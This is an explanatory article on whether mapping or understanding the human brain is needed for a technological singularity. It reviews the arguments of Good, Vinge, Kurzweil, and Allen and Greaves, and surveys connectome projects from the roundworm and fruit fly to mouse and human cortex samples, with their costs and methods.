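# Could mapping and understanding the human brain bring about a technological singularity?

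## What is meant by a technological singularity and by mapping the brain?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can foresee or follow. Brain mapping means charting a brain's cells and the connections between them. Some writers hold that no singularity can happen until scientists have mapped or understood the human brain. Others think brain science could trigger one, and still others think the brain has little to do with it, since engineers may build intelligent machines by other means. The disagreement is partly about words, because "singularity", "map", "model" and "understand" each have more than one meaning.

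### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in the 1950s. He thought technology was advancing so fast that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

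The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

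Good also answered the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomic, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. Much of his argument depends on that guess, because he held that the intelligence explosion starts only above the human level.

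Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of new technology. He expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Humans can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, which often limits how quickly other animals adapt. Vinge argued that minds able to run such tests even faster would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and he saw no reason they couldn't create still more intelligent minds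 in less and less time.

That last step goes beyond Good's argument, which gives a reason to expect better machines but not to expect them at ever shorter intervals. If each improvement were much harder than the one before, the machines might keep improving without the pace accelerating.

Both men gave dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left to run. He listed four ways in which it might come:

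- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Links between people and computers become so close that one may reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find means to improve the natural human intellect.

All of Vinge's routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, and in his account none requires a map of the brain. He called work on networks and on links between people and machines "intelligence amplification". He thought it much easier than pure AI, because the human brain already works and nobody has to begin by "figuring out what we really are". A slow connection to the brain might not need precisely chosen neurons, he thought, since people learn flexibly, but a fast one, into the optic nerve, would require knowing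 the fine-scale architecture of vision.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. When the inputs that excite a neuron outweigh those that inhibit it by enough to cross a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down the axon to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a substance into a gap about 20 to 40 nanometres wide, and that substance makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Other synapses are electrical, with a gap about a tenth as wide.

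*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce brains in computers, gives typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for human neurons in the cortex and hippocampus. Much of that evidence comes from hospital patients. During a task, some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 spikes a second or more. Not all neurons spike. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, biologists think that only a few do, and the motor neurons appear to rely on signals that vary continuously in strength.

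The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but this figure is uncertain. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, and 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the total to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another group later used the same counting technique on five brains from women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of about 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and errors of method but found no clear explanation for the difference. Together, the two intervals span 61 to 99 billion, though the argument about a singularity does not depend on the exact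 number.

Synapse counts are even less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates ranging from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron, the highest from a study of 158 neurons in small blocks of cortex. For 86 billion neurons, that gives 43 trillion to 1.3 quadrillion synapses, after halving the product, as Nowinski does, to avoid counting each synapse twice. The low end is hard to believe, because the best estimate for the neocortex alone, the larger part of the cortex, is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, which already exceeds the textbook figure of 100 trillion for the entire brain. The number also differs between people and changes as they learn.

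### A map, a record, a model and an explanation

People often use "mapping the brain" without distinguishing between four achievements: a map of the brain's wiring, a record of its activity, a working model of it, and an explanation of how it thinks. Achieving one does not guarantee the others.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that join them. Researchers make one by imaging dead tissue finely enough to see single synapses. The map shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strongly they act on one another or when they fire. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems. The clearest example is the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram biologists have had since 1986. When Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs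 of them, the signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because the neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

A record of activity, taken from a living brain, shows when neurons were active but not the connections through which one drove another. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even a full record probably wouldn't be enough by itself to settle how the brain works. Different settings of the neurons and synapses in a model can produce much the same activity, so a model that matches the record may still have the wrong mechanism. Researchers learn more when they switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what changes.

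A working model is a program that takes input and produces activity or behaviour. It may rest on a detailed map, a coarse one or none. Researchers use the phrase "whole-brain model" in different senses. In much of neuroscience it means a model that divides the brain into regions, with equations for each region's activity and links between regions estimated from a type of MRI scan. According to *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026), most such models reproduce the brain's spontaneous activity, or its response to a disturbance, but carry out no cognitive task. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of a brain's neurons.

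An explanation of the brain would set out the principles by which it turns sensation into thought and action, in terms a person can follow and check. A model does not automatically provide one, because someone could run a program that matched a brain in every response and still not know why it worked. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* treats a model that performs well as a new object of study from which scientists may extract principles, so the explanation would come after the model. An explanation could also come without a complete map, if the principles turned out to be few and general.

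### Simulation and emulation

A working model of a brain can be a simulation or an emulation, terms that Zanichelli and colleagues take from a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original but does not necessarily reproduce the internal causes behind them. An *emulation* produces the same outputs because it implements the same internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of biological detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain.

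Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of its author's brain, so more training on the same pages would not make the model equivalent to an emulation.

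Nobody yet knows what level of detail a brain emulation needs. It might be neurons and synapses, the separate compartments within a neuron, or single molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven dimensions of biological detail, such as the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the treatment of plasticity, the changes by which a brain learns. They also set a minimum that a model must reach before it can count as an emulation. A model that reaches it is only a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately. The researchers want that measurement to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as the prediction of neural activity.

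A singularity does not by definition require an emulation, because Good defines ultraintelligence by what a machine can do, regardless of how it works. The distinction matters when someone proposes to reach superhuman intelligence by copying a brain, because a copy that fails in unfamiliar situations would be a poor starting point for inventing anything.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Brain knowledge is *necessary* for a singularity if none can happen without it. This is a strong claim, because one credible route that doesn't require understanding the brain would put it in doubt. Vinge's awakening networks would be such a route if someone could explain how a network wakes up. Good's requirement was looser than knowledge of the brain, since he asked designers to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both".

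To claim that brain knowledge would be *sufficient* is to claim that a singularity would follow once people had it. This claim needs extra premises, because copying a human brain would most directly produce a mind of human ability. One could run the copy faster, but Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for minds that are superhuman only in speed, and thought them profoundly different from the strong kind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would ever add up to a human insight.

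Brain knowledge is *helpful* if it would make a singularity come sooner. This can be true even if both of the stronger claims are false. For example, a discovery about how brains learn might save AI researchers ten years of trial and error, even if they would have succeeded without it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Brain knowledge could also improve forecasts without making a singularity come sooner. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected computers to equal the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude short. Better neuroscience could have narrowed that disagreement.

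Each of these claims also depends on which achievement a writer means. An explanation of thought could be necessary for a singularity even if a complete map is not. An emulation that worked and could be improved might be sufficient even if nobody could explain it. Someone who says that a singularity must wait for neuroscience therefore has to specify whether they mean a map, a record, a model or an explanation.

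## Why would a singularity need the human brain to be mapped or understood?

A computer that ran as many operations a second as a brain would still need a program, and when the writers in this debate took up the question, nobody knew how to write one that thought as well as a person. Brains already think that well, so an engineer who knew how they do it would have something to build from. I. J. Good, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Paul Allen with Mark Greaves all argued along these lines when they tied a singularity to brain science. They differed on how much knowledge of the brain was needed, and Allen and Greaves started from much the same premise as Kurzweil but reached the opposite conclusion about when a singularity could come.

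### Good: the brain, or thought, or both

Good asked designers to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. He wanted a theory of how groups of neurons hold memories and meanings, not a map of the brain, and he tried to develop that theory by modifying an older one.

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together would gradually form a group, a "cell assembly", and activity could keep circulating in the group after the sight or sound that started it had gone. An assembly could then stand for a thing or an idea. Good divided Hebb's assemblies into smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, and used them to explain how a brain stores meanings and recalls them. He treated recall as a statistical problem, in which the brain estimates from incomplete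 clues which stored item fits best. He thought that remembering meaning takes less storage than remembering exact words. People who hear a talk, for example, often remember what the speaker meant but seldom the wording.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network whose behaviour the subassembly theory would partly explain. Its makers would give the network senses and a means of acting, reward and punish it, and teach it much as people teach a child. If they chose its settings correctly, the network would largely handle meaning by itself, so they might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics. They would find those settings through speculation, theory and experiment, getting closer with each attempt.

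Good's requirement can be met by understanding more about either the human brain or human thought. Psychologists, logicians and linguists can study thought without examining the brain, and much of Good's own paper is about probability, information retrieval and the meaning of words. If that kind of knowledge is enough, a singularity doesn't need neuroscience. Good also doesn't specify how much more we need to understand. And his requirement covers only the first machine, since he declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

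Good did mention simulating a brain neuron by neuron, but mainly to discuss the price. At ten dollars for each artificial neuron, he estimated that a whole brain's worth might cost a hundred billion dollars. That implies ten billion neurons, far below today's estimates. He doubted that anyone would spend so much. Someone had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good thought backers were unlikely to put up more than a thousandth of that.

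I. J. Good took hints about hardware from brain anatomy. The cortex has billions of neurons working at once, so he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do an enormous number of things in parallel. But he added that neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of them as spares, so a machine with reliable parts might manage with far fewer operations.

### Kurzweil: reading the software off the brain

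Kurzweil gave the brain a much larger role. He set out his argument in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The essay's title is his name for the claim that information technologies, including brain scanning, improve exponentially.

In the essay, Kurzweil first estimated the computing power of a whole brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second at each connection, which gave 20 million billion calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. But he called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because a machine also needs what he called the software of intelligence. He thought the "most compelling scenario" for getting it was to copy the brain's design, which had taken evolution several billion years to produce and was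 now available to study. In the book, he wrote that AI researchers had mostly used other methods simply because they lacked the tools to see how the brain works.

Scanning would supply the tools for mapping the brain. One method is to freeze a dead brain and examine it one very thin slice at a time. Scanning a living brain is harder, and Kurzweil compared it to studying an unfamiliar computer. Magnetic sensors placed around the case would show which circuit board was active during each task, but little about how the board worked. Engineers would need to attach probes to the circuits to learn that. Functional MRI, the most common method of scanning brain activity, is like the sensors around the case. At the time, it resolved details of one to three millimetres, which was far too coarse to show single neurons.

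Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain with nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the neurons nearby and send the data out by radio. The tightly packed lining of those capillaries, the blood-brain barrier, would obstruct them. A robot small enough to slip through would be about 20 nanometres across, which leaves little room for machinery. Kurzweil therefore suggested, among other schemes, that the robot stay in the blood vessel and push a thin arm through the wall. The arm would need to reach only about 50 microns, since almost every neuron lies within two or three cell widths of a capillary. In 2001 he expected workable nanobots by around 2030, and in 2005 he revised the date to the 2020s.

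Researchers would next turn the scans into models, one brain region at a time, and extract the methods each region uses. Kurzweil thought they would not have to copy every connection, because the brain's wiring repeats. He estimated that a human brain holds around a billion billion bits of information, while the compressed genome holds less than a billion. Only about half of the compressed genome, by his estimate, describes the brain's initial state. The genes specify the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and development repeats it billions of times. He also argued that a region is simpler to model than the neurons in it, just as one can describe a computer's instruction set in a few pages without describing the physics of its transistors.

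The genome argument gives some reason to think that the brain's basic principles could be few, but less reason to think that people will find them soon. A short description can be very hard to decipher, and the genome produces an intelligent adult only after years of growth and experience. Kurzweil took experience into account, and thought it made the brain about a billion times as complex as the genome.

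Kurzweil's best example of the method was Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing. Watts used studies of particular types of neuron and their connections to write software that could locate and identify sounds in real time. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil reported that a speech-recognition system with Watts's model as its front end could pick out one speaker against background sounds, which automated systems had not managed before. This is evidence that brain knowledge can help engineers, but weaker evidence that they could reproduce reasoning or invention the same way, since Watts modelled the processing of sound. Kurzweil expected spindle cells, a type of neuron that he associated with love, anger and other complex emotions, to be hard to model. There are only about 80,000 of them, but they connect to so many other regions that researchers would need better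 models of those regions first.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had asked the more basic question of whether human intelligence might fall just below the level needed to understand itself. If a singularity required people to understand the brain and they could not, it would never happen. Kurzweil replied that nobody has to hold the whole brain in mind, because people can build models that contain smaller models and let computers handle the detail. That is a good reply if people need only a working model, but it is less convincing if they need an explanation, which a working model may not provide.

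Once researchers understood the brain's methods, they would improve them, combine them with other AI techniques and run them on faster machines. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would understand every brain region in detail within two decades. He also predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines indistinguishable from people in conversation by 2029. He thought such machines would then far surpass human intelligence because they can copy what they learn to one another and redesign themselves, and he predicted the singularity for 2045. The date for understanding every brain region has passed, and biologists do not yet fully understand even the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

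### Kurzweil's other routes

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil presented reverse engineering the brain as one of several "compelling scenarios". In another, engineers would use massively parallel neural networks and other methods to teach machines to understand language. The machines would read the world's books, magazines and journals, and then gather more knowledge from the web on their own. In the Edge essay, he called reverse engineering a critical source of knowledge to use alongside other approaches, but denied that it was the only route to "strong" AI, meaning AI as capable as people.

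*The Singularity Is Near* even describes a successful AI method, backpropagation, that Kurzweil thought the brain could not use. Backpropagation adjusts the strength of a network's simulated synapses after each trial to bring its answers closer to the right ones. Kurzweil credited it with reviving research on neural networks in the 1980s. He thought real neurons could not work this way because mammalian brains did not seem to have the backward connections it would require. On his account, then, this training method did not come from studies of the brain, although the idea of an artificial neuron did.

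In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) agreed with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that people could achieve human-level AI "even if we never looked at the brain at all", and said that AI research had mostly gone that way already. He expected it to emerge through hundreds of steps, as narrow systems gradually became less narrow. He said reverse engineering the brain was now "more of an existence proof" that people would eventually understand how the brain operates.

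This changes the role of brain science in Kurzweil's argument. If understanding the brain is necessary, a singularity can't happen before people achieve it. As a fallback, that understanding instead limits how long they might have to wait, because AI researchers who find no better method can eventually copy the brain's. Slow progress in neuroscience would then give him less reason to be confident that the software will arrive by a certain date, but it would not delay a singularity that came by another route.

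### Allen and Greaves: the same need, a later date

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it a very long way off. To get one on anything like Kurzweil's schedule, they wrote, people would need a massive acceleration in their understanding of "every facet of the human brain". AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, broke their case into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Condensed, the steps are these:

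1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even with good scans they would need to know how the parts behave.
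5. AI researchers are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045.
6. Human-level AI, and a singularity that depends on it, are therefore unlikely by 2045.

The claims about dates rest on a view of how science advances. Allen and Greaves thought that insights come unpredictably, between long stretches of slow laboratory work, and that a new paradigm sometimes forces scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. They also described a "complexity brake", in which the more people understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to understand it further.

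In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not answered the arguments in his book. If he was right, the omission matters, because he claims in the book that brain regions are simpler to model than the neurons in them. That is nearly the opposite of Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake", the idea that natural systems become harder to understand the more deeply we study them.

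The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because several unlikely routes can together make a likely outcome. If, for illustration, the three routes to the software were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by 2045, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance for each route, it would be about 27 per cent. Allen and Greaves could answer that the routes are not independent, because the complexity brake slows them all and so makes them likely to fail together. If they were bound to succeed or fail together, three routes would offer no better odds than one.

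### If a premise is false

Nobody in this exchange thought hardware alone was enough for human-level AI. If it were, the date of human-level AI would depend only on the price of computing, and Kurzweil's forecasts of cheap computing would be nearly enough to predict it. If brain science moved as fast as he predicted, his preferred route would be available and a singularity in 2045 would be possible, although people would still have to get from human-level machines to superhuman ones.

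If engineers can duplicate a brain without understanding it, a singularity might need an extremely detailed map but no explanation of how thought works. Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued this in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, reasoning that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

If AI researchers can build human-level intelligence from scratch, a singularity requires neither a map nor an explanation of the brain. Allen and Greaves might be wrong in other ways too, but this one most weakens the general claim that a singularity has to wait for brain science, because in the other cases the software would still come from the brain.

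The list of routes may also be too short, since it covers only ways of making human-level AI. Vinge thought a singularity could also come from people with improved brains or from people closely linked to computers. A machine might not have to be equivalent to a brain, either. The explosion Good described depends on a single ability, designing better machines, so a machine that excelled at that but was hopeless at ordinary conversation might be enough to start it. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* similarly complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite.

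Allen and Greaves also made the stronger claim that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". This seems inconsistent with a list in which understanding the brain is only one of three routes. It makes more sense if they believed that every route requires some kind of understanding. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how its parts behave, and building a mind from scratch would require knowing what thinking involves, perhaps from psychology or from experiments with programs. Read that way, their claim is close to Good's "the human brain or human thought or both".

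Producing intelligence does not strictly require understanding it. An engineer who writes every rule in a program has to know the rules, but one who trains a network may not, as both Good and Kurzweil saw. Good expected his network to learn most of the semantics by itself, and Kurzweil wrote that the self-organizing methods of his own field, pattern recognition, often produce complex behaviour that their designers cannot predict. Evolution produced the human brain with no understanding at all, but it took billions of years. Understanding could therefore still be necessary for producing intelligence by 2045, and Allen and Greaves needed only this weaker claim against Kurzweil.

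Their evidence about speed is weak. AI Impacts considered the claims that neither brain science nor AI is advancing fast enough to be the controversial premises, and found too little support in the article to judge them. People with at least as much expertise disagreed, so AI Impacts treated both questions as open. It wanted comparable measures of how far each field had come and how fast it was moving. Without them, even someone who agrees that progress is slow and that much work remains can't tell whether researchers will finish before a given year. The same objection applies to Kurzweil. He reported that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, but he had no comparable measure of how well anyone understood the brain.

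## How much of any brain has been mapped, and what would a human map take?

Progress in mapping the brain is easier to measure than progress in understanding it, because one can count the neurons and synapses in a map. Biologists have finished maps of the nervous systems of a roundworm and a fruit fly. They have mapped about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one, and people have checked only a small part of each sample. The cost of going further depends mainly on imaging the tissue and correcting the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images.

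### How researchers make a connectome

Kurzweil hoped that nanobots would scan living brains from the inside. So far, researchers have made every connectome from preserved tissue, which they destroy in the process.

To map brain tissue, researchers first fix it, treating it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. For *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024) used a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. According to the study's preprint, *A connectomic study of a petascale fragment of human cerebral cortex*, the team preserved the sample quickly, stained it with heavy metals, which make cell membranes visible in an electron microscope, and set it in resin so it was firm enough to cut.

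A machine with a diamond knife then cut the block into 5,019 slices, each about 30 nanometres thick, which the team mounted on tape, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Together, the slices are only about 0.15 millimetres thick. Since the sample's volume is about one cubic millimetre, it must be a broad, thin slab, and many of its neurons will have lost branches where the slab was cut from the surrounding tissue.

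Researchers then image the slices with electron microscopes, because ordinary light microscopes blur together details less than a few hundred nanometres apart, and the gap at a synapse is much narrower than that. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021), which announced the first release of the human data, gives the resolution as 4 nanometres. Imaging the slices took a year, even with a microscope that scans with many beams at once.

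In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) used a different method to image a male fruit fly. A beam of ions shaves the surface of a block of tissue, and a microscope photographs each newly exposed face. Seven of these microscopes ran over 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side.

Software then has to line the pictures up, because slices shift and distort. Researchers who image a brain in separate blocks also have to deal with a small gap wherever two blocks meet. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that Google's team closed these gaps in the fly with a generative AI model, which made the tissue look continuous so that the seams mostly didn't matter in later steps. The model's additions are guesses about thin layers of missing tissue.

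Another program, a type of neural network, traces each neuron by filling in the space inside its membrane from one picture to the next. Other programs find the synapses. In the male fly, about 82 per cent of the synaptic sites that the software marked were real, and it found about 81 per cent of the real ones.

The last step is proofreading, in which people correct the tracing software's errors. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one. A single false join can give a neuron a whole set of connections that belong to another cell. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading the male fly map took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

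### What the maps contain

The table orders the main maps by the size of the animal's brain. The figures for the worm, the female fly and the mouse come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for the male fly come from Berg and colleagues. The cell and synapse counts for the human sample come from Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Completeness |
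|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical, 600 electrical | whole nervous system, a composite of five worms |
| Female fruit fly, brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | about 140,000 | over 50 million | whole brain |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 (preprint), 2026 (journal) | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites | whole central nervous system, with both ends traced for 40 per cent of connections |
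| Mouse, visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2 per cent of the brain, with few proofread neurons |
| Human, temporal cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | 0.00007 per cent of the brain, with 104 proofread neurons |

Mapping the worm took 15 years. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, joined the laboratory that mapped it as a graduate student in 1971. According to International Business Times, he recalls that the team had bought a giant computer to assemble the map automatically and took about two years to realize that it was far too weak. The computer had 64 kilobytes of memory. The team instead printed the pictures and traced the neurons by hand in coloured pen. Combining five worms was a reasonable shortcut because worms of this species have very similar wiring, although even genetically identical ones differ in some synapses. Biologists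 have since made about ten more maps from individual worms.

The next animal up in size should be the larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, but its map is unfinished. Researchers have imaged a whole larval brain finely enough to see synapses, and software has traced it. In late 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected proofreading to take a few more years. If finished, the map could be the first complete connectome of a vertebrate brain.

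The FlyWire project's map of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, took an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading. The male fly's map adds the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers had mapped nerve cords before, but not from the same flies as the brains. With both parts from one animal, they can follow a path from a sense organ through the brain to the neurons that move a leg. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system. *Cell* published the study on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The map contains 166,691 neurons according to the preprint, which is consistent with the "over 166,000" in news reports.

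News reports differ more on the number of connections, because they count different things. International Business Times gives more than 300 million, while *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), a Russian news article, gives about 125 million. Both figures are consistent with the preprint. In a fly, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites. The software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, or about seven receiving sites per sending site. The team could assign both ends to a proofread neuron for 125 million connections, or 40.1 per cent of the total. These link 25.6 million pairs of neurons, with about five connections per pair. Synapse totals from different maps are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each team counted.

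As the 40 per cent figure also shows, "complete" here means that the map includes almost every neuron, but not every connection. Of the 141,780 neuron nuclei that the software detected, 98.9 per cent belong to a proofread neuron. (The total of 166,691 is higher because it includes sensory axons that enter from elsewhere in the body.) But while 94 per cent of the sending sites belong to proofread neurons, only 42 per cent of the receiving sites do. The team proofread every fragment with more than 100 connections, so the missing sites are presumably on smaller fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Pairs of neurons with many synapses between them should still show up as connected, but the map could miss weaker links. The map is very useful for finding circuits, but it's less clear whether it's good enough for copying a fly.

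The mouse sample measures roughly 0.9 by 1.3 by 0.8 millimetres. According to *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, this is large enough to contain the whole dendritic tree of a typical cortical neuron. Axons can run much further, so many of the cells that send signals into the sample or receive signals from it lie outside it.

The human sample contains about 57,000 cells, but only 16,000 are neurons. About 32,000 are glia, the brain's supporting cells, and 8,000 belong to blood vessels. Proofreaders had fully corrected only 104 of the neurons, less than one per cent. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* rounds the sample to a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007 per cent, which fits a brain of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres. One of their tables gives 0.000001 per cent,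 which is about 70 times too small.

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Medical Xpress reported in May 2024 that the Harvard and Google team behind the human sample would next map the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. In September 2025, the largest mouse projects were aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The scientists behind the male fly map plan to map two small fish next, larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*. One of them, Carlos Ribeiro, said in a Champalimaud Foundation statement quoted by Live Science that the fly work provides a technical roadmap for future projects in mice and humans.

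### Swelling, colouring and automatic proofreading

Three newer techniques could make mammalian maps much cheaper. The first, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue so that a less powerful microscope can be used. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls its contents apart evenly. If the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, two details 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. Versions such as LICONN reach a resolution of about 20 nanometres in the plane of the image. Zanichelli and colleagues judge this fine enough to trace all the neurons in a block of mouse cortex.

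Expansion also preserves molecular labels. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells well but reveals very little about which proteins they contain, and proteins such as receptors affect how strongly one neuron acts on another. A map made with light microscopy could include some of these proteins. The drawback so far is speed. Although some light-microscope systems have imaged entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes can, they did so at a lower resolution.

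The second technique labels neurons so that software is less likely to confuse them. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organization, puts genes for combinations of proteins into brain cells and stains the proteins with coloured antibodies, so that neighbouring neurons show up in different colours. If a thin axon disappears and a similar one appears further on, software can compare their colours to decide whether they are the same axon.

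Bitbow, a related system in flies, uses five fluorescent proteins, each of which can appear in any of three parts of the cell. That makes 15 marks that can each be on or off, which gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible labels, excluding the one with every mark off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a unique label for each would take at least 27 marks, and more if cells acquired them at random. Software may not need unique labels, though, because it only has to tell a neuron from others that run close to it. Researchers have shown in principle that barcodes can match fragments across a gap, but they have not yet mapped a mammal's brain this way.

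The third is PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons that Google Research released in May 2025. According to Max Schons' 2026 essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour with very high accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, write that the newest tracing methods reduce important kinds of error at least tenfold. They think this lowers the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre.

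### Two prices for a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published estimates of what a complete mouse connectome would require. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take up to 17 years. Schons writes that these figures made brain emulation seem absurd to him at the time.

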